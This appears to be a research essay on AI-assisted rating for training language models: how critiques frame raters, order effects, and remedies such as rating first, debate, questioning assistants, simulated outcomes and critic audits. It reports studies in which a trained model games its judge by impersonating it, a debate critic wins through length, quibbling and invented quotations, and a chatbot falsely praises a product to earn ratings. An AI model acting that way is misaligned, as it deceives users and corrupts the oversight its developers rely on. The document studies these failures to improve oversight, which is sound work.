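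Velleman's argument is compatible with some framings being better than others. "Contains a factual error" is a worse description than the one about orbits because it leaves out how small the error is and where it came from. A rater who has the more specific description can work out the vaguer one, but not the reverse. This gives a developer a reason to prefer specific critiques, though it leaves open which specifics to mention.

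### When the order of the critiques matters

When a rater reads several critiques, their order can also affect the rating. As a simple model, suppose that each critique moves the rater's score halfway toward the score it suggests. If the rater starts at 5, and one critique suggests 8 and another suggests 2, the final score is 4.25 when the rater reads the higher suggestion first and 5.75 when the rater reads the lower one first.

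| Order | After the first comment | After the second comment |
|---|---|---|
| 8, then 2 | 6.5 | 4.25 |
| 2, then 8 | 3.5 | 5.75 |

The rater has read the same two comments in both cases, but the final scores are 1.5 points apart and lie on opposite sides of the starting point. In general, the gap is w² × (x − y), where x and y are the suggested scores and w is the share of the distance that each comment moves the rater toward its suggested score. At w = 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.24.

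In this model, the last comment has the most influence. In practice, the first comment might have more if it determines where the rater looks afterward, as ChatGPT's review seemed to do for the developers Tufano and colleagues studied.

Sobel's ice cream tasters face a similar problem, and varying the order works well for them because the aftertaste of one flavor isn't part of the next flavor. But understanding one argument may depend on having met another, so the effect of an earlier argument on a later one isn't always a distortion. Two people could read the same ten books about caring for an elderly parent in different orders and reach different views of what a daughter owes her mother, without either misreading anything.

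It is hard to say what would make one order the right one. If the rater's present preference decides which order to trust, that preference can't be corrected, even though we ask what an informed rater would prefer because people can be mistaken. If the informed rater's preference decides, the answer may be circular, because each order could produce a rater who approves of it.

The order in which raters learn the facts matters less if they reach the same judgment either way. Raters who learn about the "/safedir" function in any order will want the security hole closed, and no order will lead them to prefer a condolence letter with the wrong name in it. Even when different orders lead to different verdicts on the details, raters may still reject many of the same answers. The idea of an informed judgment is therefore a clear guide wherever most orders lead to the same verdict.

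Some developers might prefer an AI system to learn an account of people's values that doesn't depend on what those people happened to read first. They would still have to check whether the account was accurate, partly against the judgments of people who had also read things in some order.

### Four conditions for calling help idealization

The cases above suggest what a critique must achieve before a developer can claim that it brings out a rater's informed judgment and doesn't merely influence the rater:

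1. What the critique adds is true.
2. The critique is balanced, in the sense that the things it leaves out would not, taken together, change the rating.
3. The rating is stable, so that it stays about the same if another truthful critic comments or if the comments come in a different order.
4. The rater endorses the rating after learning how the critic chose what to mention.

A critique can be balanced in this sense without containing equal amounts of praise and blame. A critique of the "/safedir" function can discuss only the security hole, because nothing it omits would make up for the hole. The critique of the answer worth 6 is unbalanced because it omits something that would offset its only claim, even though that claim is true.

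Ratings can vary between critics because one critic found something important that the others missed, so stability is an imperfect test of whether a rating is informed. If only one critic in five spots the problem with "/safedir_old", the rating based on that critique will differ from the others and be the best of them. A better test is whether the rating settles once the rater has read all five critiques. If it does, the earlier differences came from missing information. If it still depends on the order or wording of the critiques, they came at least partly from framing.

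Some ratings ought to be unstable. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* points out that a definition of baldness would be worse if it drew a sharp line between two nearly identical heads, and suggests that when equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, neither life is better. Similarly, it may be that neither of the two answers about the moon is better, and a developer could record them as a tie.

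Endorsement is needed because critics might agree for a bad reason. A company could train all its critics to look especially hard for faults in answers that criticize the company. Every fault they reported could be real, and they would all report much the same ones. A rater who discovered the policy might well say they would have judged the answers differently if the critics had examined all of them equally closely. This wouldn't prove that the rating was wrong, but the developer could no longer present it as what the rater thinks on reflection.

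### Whether meeting the conditions is enough

A rating could meet all four conditions and still be further from the informed judgment than an unassisted one. In the detective story, the comment about the clue is true, nothing important is missing, any critic might make it, and the rater approves of how the critic chose it. But the rater still can't tell how the ending would strike someone who hadn't read the critique.

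The conditions mainly concern what the rater learns, but an informed judgment also requires time and sound reasoning. A rater with three minutes may do worse with twelve balanced comments than with a single comment about the worst flaw. A short critique of the most serious problem may therefore be better for a busy rater, even though it is less balanced.

Critics can also share an omission. If no available critic knows about a certain vulnerability, the ratings will be stable and raters will have no reason to complain about the selection, so nobody will know that the critique fails the condition of balance. All four conditions have this practical problem, because a developer has no complete list of relevant facts to compare a critique with and must rely on indirect tests like those in the next section.

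Endorsement is also an uncertain test, because the critiques may have changed the rater who gives it. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone considering marriage who knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. Their preferences offer no stable standard for the choice. Raters could face the reverse situation, in which they would be satisfied with whichever critic they used. A rater who spends a month with the critic that stresses accuracy may come to see courtesy as a distraction, and so approve of a critic that ignores it. A month with the other critic might have led them to the opposite view.

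A stricter version of the condition would require approval from more than one group of raters, including those who have read neither critic and those who have read the other one. This would make it harder for a critic to win approval just by persuading people. It could also exclude helpful critics, because raters who haven't yet understood a problem may see no reason to want a critic that looks for it.

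Even with these gaps, the conditions work well for the cases that matter most in code review. A rater who confirms that a function opens "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" has learned something true, and further comments are unlikely to reverse the judgment. Few people would object to a critic that looks for security holes. Learning that a letter is "cold" gives a rater much less basis for a judgment.

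### If critiques help to create the rater's preferences

The argument so far assumes that the rater has an informed judgment for the critique to bring out. Kanwal and Tran (2026) question this assumption in *Constructive Alignment*. Drawing on psychology and economics, they argue that preferences come in layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, that they change over time, and that people construct them through interaction with their surroundings. On this view, asking someone for a preference already shapes it. A developer should therefore ask which kinds of influence on raters are acceptable, and can't evaluate assisted ratings just by measuring their distance from a fixed target.

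Raters scored the same chatbot reply inconsistently, and suggestions easily changed their scores, which fits this picture well. The security hole fits it less well, since the rater presumably wanted the files kept private all along and was only wrong about what the code did. Kanwal and Tran's mathematical model covers both cases, because it represents a person's beliefs separately from their preferences and allows one to affect the other. In their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken folk theories about education changed what the students preferred. The claim that help brings out an informed judgment is strongest when a critique corrects a belief and the rating changes as a result, and weakest when the critique changes how much the rater cares about something.

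Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on how an AI system may influence people:

- It should not put a person's short-term wants and long-term commitments into greater conflict.
- The person should not regret the outcome when looking back.
- It should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

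This list includes truth and endorsement in another form, but none of the four conditions limits how far preferences may move. Each condition applies to one rating at a time, so they can miss a slow change in preferences.

Suppose a rater's concern for brevity is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Without critiques it would stay there, but with a critic that often mentions wordiness it rises by a point a week. Every comment might be fair, and the rater might approve of each one. Kanwal and Tran would cap both the gap between the two paths at any moment and the total of the gaps over time. If the cap on the gap were 8, the gap would exceed it in the ninth week. After ten weeks the weekly gaps would add up to 55.

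The result depends heavily on the baseline. If comments from an experienced human colleague would have raised the rater's concern for brevity by 0.8 points a week, the gap after ten weeks would be only 2 points. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies, and suggest a human tutor as a possible one for education. They also warn against using no intervention as the baseline where people's preferences already reflect harm such as discrimination or addiction. A rater's unassisted judgment isn't neutral either, because the length and polish of the answers have already influenced it. Strictly limiting movement away from that judgment would also protect raters' taste for long, agreeable answers.

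Kanwal and Tran say that their constraints are "not uniquely correct" and that choosing among possible constraints involves moral judgments. The same is true of the four conditions. A developer can't use their approach to work out how much brevity is worth, but under it the developer is responsible for how critiques affect what raters care about, even when every critique is accurate. They recommend stricter requirements where there is more influence. A critic that comments once on a single function would then need far less scrutiny than one the same raters read every working day for a year.

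## Ways to make ratings depend less on the assistant's framing

Any help for raters has to leave something out. Even when quotations shown without a verdict made fact-checkers more accurate, an AI had picked the quotations. Developers can't remove the influence of this selection, but they can change what help raters see and when they see it, and they can measure the influence that remains.

### Rating first, then revising

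One simple remedy is to ask raters for a judgment before showing them the critique, then let them revise it. The first rating records their initial impression, and the change between the two ratings gives a rough measure of the critique's influence.

Some annotation projects, such as *WhoSaidIt*, already have annotators do their own work before they see a model's. In *SciPaths* (2026), experts listed the earlier contributions that a scientific paper had depended on, and those with AI help drafted their own list before consulting a model. In a pilot, pairs of experts agreed about as often with AI help as without it, whereas AI suggestions had raised agreement sharply in the study by Schroeder and colleagues. The order may not explain this difference, because the pilot was small and the task was different.

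Research on advice commonly uses the same three steps of a first judgment, advice and a final judgment, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains. When the judgments are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight a person gives the advice:

weight = (final rating − first rating) / (advised rating − first rating)

If a rater scores an answer 6, a critic suggests 2 and the rater settles on 4, the weight is 0.5. This is the reliance, w, in the earlier model of assisted ratings.

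*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an AI's estimates influence experts' own. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with the AI's estimates on the screen. In their final estimates, they gave a weight of about 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, and a ten-second time limit increased the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. The AI reduced their average error by two to three percentage points. But on whether an image had more than 25% tumor cells, a threshold that matters for DNA testing, the experts switched to the AI's side 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

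The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so these weights probably overstate its influence. Someone who looks at an image a second time will often make a better estimate, which will tend to be closer to a reasonably accurate AI's. To measure a critic's influence, a developer needs to know how much raters change their minds without a critic.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether deciding first also protects people from an assistant's mistakes. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think. They either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to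 click to see it.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Help shown at once | Designs meant to prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The designs helped when the AI was wrong about a meal, but participants still did much worse on those meals than people working without AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. People also tended to trust and prefer the designs that left them most exposed to the AI's mistakes, so a developer who chose a rating tool by raters' preferences could easily choose a worse one.

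A newer experiment, *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), found a large overall gain when people could try a problem before consulting AI. It gave 130 people two puzzles that tend to prompt a wrong first answer. People without AI solved 33.0% of them, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start solved 48.8%. Those who could try each puzzle first solved 38.5% on the first attempt and 66.7% in the end. They also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as the group that had it from the start.

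ChatGPT's replies in Hussein Keke and colleagues' experiment were always correct, so using it more could only help. The experiment therefore tested whether deciding first reduces under-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues' results on the AI's mistakes concern over-reliance. Nobody has shown both benefits for raters reading critiques.

Raters should also be able to record that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%, though it made them more likely to overrule the AI. If a rater answers "can't tell" before seeing the critique and gives a firm preference afterward, the developer knows that the critique supplied most of the judgment.

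The main drawback of this remedy is that it requires a second rating for every comparison. A developer can offset some of the extra work by having another rater check only the ratings that changed.

### Opposed critics

If one critic can steer a rater, a second critic arguing the other way might cancel the effect. This is the idea behind debate, which has had mixed results with human judges. According to the review in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates in 2022 did not help people answer questions about a text they could only partly see. Later experiments were more successful when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found this with AI debaters, and also found that debaters optimized to be more persuasive helped judges more.

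Persuasiveness had the opposite effect when only one adviser spoke. In this setup, called consultancy, researchers assign the adviser an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. According to the review in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger advisers made judges agree with them more often and judge less accurately. A 2024 paper led by Zachary Kenton used weak language models as judges instead of humans and tested many more tasks. When the judge could see all the relevant information, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

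Raters can usually see the whole answer but may not understand it. Two recent experiments with people are closer to this situation. In one, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single AI.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns a side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with the debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The debate group started much lower, so its 16-point gain probably overstates the effect, but its final accuracy was still about 9 points higher. Combining several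 people's weighted votes raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate does not stop wording from influencing the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or lean on an early impression, without changing the facts of the story. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. They kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in wording probably matter less.

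### Debate as a source of training rewards

Two 2026 papers tested debate as a way to produce the judgments that train a model. In both, the judges were AI models and the tasks had answers that the researchers could check automatically.

In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The critic could agree, so it never had to attack a correct answer. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compares this setup with one in which the judge heard only the first model defending its own solution.

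The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so a single critique was about as useful as a full debate and took less work.

For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judges largely stopped checking for themselves. One of these judges worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, because it summarized the critic's opinion instead. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge will verify what the critic says. With only five pairs, they can't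 be sure this rule holds generally, but a developer could apply the same two tests to human raters.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model on the judge's verdicts. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. They used the true answers only to measure progress.

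Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge. When a critic was trained at the same time to expose errors, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

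Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions, as raters do in RLHF. The model learned to exploit this setup faster than the single-solution one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

The researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, and in early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length. They then limited its critiques to 150 words, which solved that problem but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to quibble with them, and with a weaker judge, it invented quotations. A developer who shows critiques to raters would therefore have reason to reward the critic for being right, as CriticGPT's trainers tried to do, rather than for changing the rater's mind.

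Training also took longer, partly because only half of it went to solving problems. The researchers do not know whether the benefits would extend to questions whose answers can't be checked, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound.

### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant can also help raters work out what they think without proposing a verdict. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used GPT-3.5 to build one that asks people about their standards. In their first study, 21 participants watched a character in a simple computer game gather apples and garbage on land divided among four owners, and judged whether it behaved respectfully.

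Each participant began by commenting on a few varied examples. The assistant then guessed which features the person was paying attention to, suggested others and asked whether they mattered. Finally, it asked about an example where it was unsure what the person's judgment would be. The dialogue took about 16 minutes, and participants then labeled 50 more scenarios.

A language model that had read the reflective dialogue predicted a participant's labels with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A version given examples and comments but no dialogue reached 59%. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone, and the accuracies were 65% and 53%, respectively.

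The method seems most useful when people disagree and the developer has few examples from each. Participants in the first study used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. A single model trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. In the second study, where people agreed more, small models trained on 30 labels from each person reached 79%, compared with 65% for the assistant.

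An assistant's questions can also steer people. Several participants told the researchers that the assistant's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant. Because participants labeled the scenarios after the dialogue, a model given the dialogue would predict their labels better whether it had revealed their standards or helped create them. The researchers could test for this by giving the same people two assistants that suggest different features and seeing whether the labels differ.

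For the "/safedir" function, such an assistant might ask, "Which paths should this function refuse?" An experienced programmer might think of "/safedir_old", but a beginner probably wouldn't. The question "Should it open /safedir_old/passwords.txt?" would help the beginner, but it reveals the flaw almost as plainly as a critique does. Questions therefore suit raters who have the relevant knowledge but haven't yet applied it.

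### Rating after seeing the consequences

Raters often have to predict whether an answer will turn out well, and the answer can influence that prediction. A shopping chatbot that falsely says a television has the resolution a customer needs will get a good rating if the customer rates it before the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the answer. Because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't get a better rating by making the rater optimistic.

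One study compared two versions of a chatbot, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after simulated outcomes. A language model played both the customer and the rater during training. Then 200 people each used one of the two chatbots to shop for a product that met a stated requirement. They rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, rated the service again, and could return the product.

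| Chatbot trained on | Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The value is −1 for buying something that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, with cheaper choices scoring higher. People were at first about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, so immediate ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the better one.

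This method needs an outcome that someone can simulate reliably. In the shopping task, the researchers had a full table of each product's features. Code also suits the method, because a developer can run the "/safedir" function on "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" and show the rater that the file opens. The rater doesn't have to trust a critic's description, although somebody still has to think of trying that path.

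When the outcome is harder to predict, the simulation itself frames the advice. A model simulating the effects of advice about a family quarrel would have to choose among many plausible reactions, and if it usually predicted reconciliation, it would lead raters to favor conciliatory advice. Liang and colleagues also say that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many steps.

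### An audit of the critic's influence

None of these remedies removes framing, so a developer also needs to measure how much ratings depend on which critic the raters saw. The audit below mainly tests whether ratings are stable, which is one of the four conditions for help to count as idealization. It uses two critics, A and B, that the developer believes are about equally accurate. All figures are invented.

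1. Draw 2,000 comparisons at random from real rating work.
2. Have the same rater judge each comparison twice, at least two weeks apart. Randomly assign each comparison to one of the five groups in the table below, with 400 in each. In the last group, half the comparisons start with critic B.
3. Count how often the choice changes in each group.
4. Ask experts to judge a subset slowly and without seeing either critique.

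| One judgment made with | The other made with | Choices that differ |
|---|---|---|
| No help | No help | 8% |
| No help | Critic A | 19% |
| No help | Critic B | 17% |
| No help | Both critics | 18% |
| Critic A | Critic B | 22% |

When only the date differs, 8% of choices change, which is ordinary inconsistency. Swapping one critic for the other changes 22%, so about 14 percentage points depend on which critic the developer used. With 400 comparisons in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points. With 100, it would be about 10.

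The subtraction slightly understates the effect, because a random slip will sometimes make a rater's two choices match when the critics would have led to different ones. If slips are equally common with and without help, the critics really lead to different choices in 0.14 / (1 − 2 × 0.08), or about 17%, of comparisons. Raters may also be more consistent when they see the same critique twice than when they work alone. A developer could check this by adding a group that sees critic A both times.

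Another reason the audit may underestimate a critic's influence in normal use is that its raters work without critiques part of the time, while in production every comparison might come with one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models the possibility that people follow advice more readily when they receive it on more of their cases. The developer could test this by varying the share of assisted comparisons from rater to rater.

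The experts' judgments help show whether ratings change because one critic finds flaws that the other misses. Of the 400 comparisons that raters judged once with each critic, 88 produced different choices. Suppose the experts agree with the choice made with critic A in 50 of these and the one made with critic B in 24, and call the other 14 ties. Critic A then seems to give raters better information, and the developer should prefer it. If the experts had split about evenly, the critics would differ mostly in what they emphasize, and the developer would have to decide openly which emphasis to train on.

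The experts should also examine some of the 312 comparisons on which the two choices matched. Suppose they check 80 and disagree with the raters on 8. That suggests about 31 errors among the 312. Ratings made with critic A would then contain about 55 errors (24 + 31), and more than half of them would be errors that raters also made with critic B, which comparing the critics with each other could not reveal.

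The audit could also look reassuring if both critics make the same error. Suppose both treat an honest statement of uncertainty as vagueness. Raters who see either critic's critiques will mark such answers down, and swapping the critics might change only 9% of choices, barely more than ordinary inconsistency. The groups that include an unassisted rating would show that both critics push raters toward more confident answers, but not whether raters were too lenient without the critiques or too harsh with them. Experts could settle that only if they don't share the critics' view, and they might share it if they use similar AI tools in their own work.

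A developer can add two kinds of evidence that don't depend on agreement. Planted flaws, like those contractors inserted for CriticGPT, are known in advance, though they test only for problems somebody thought to plant. Records of what happened later, such as bug reports or returned purchases, can reveal problems nobody anticipated. These records take months to accumulate and exist only for answers someone acted on.
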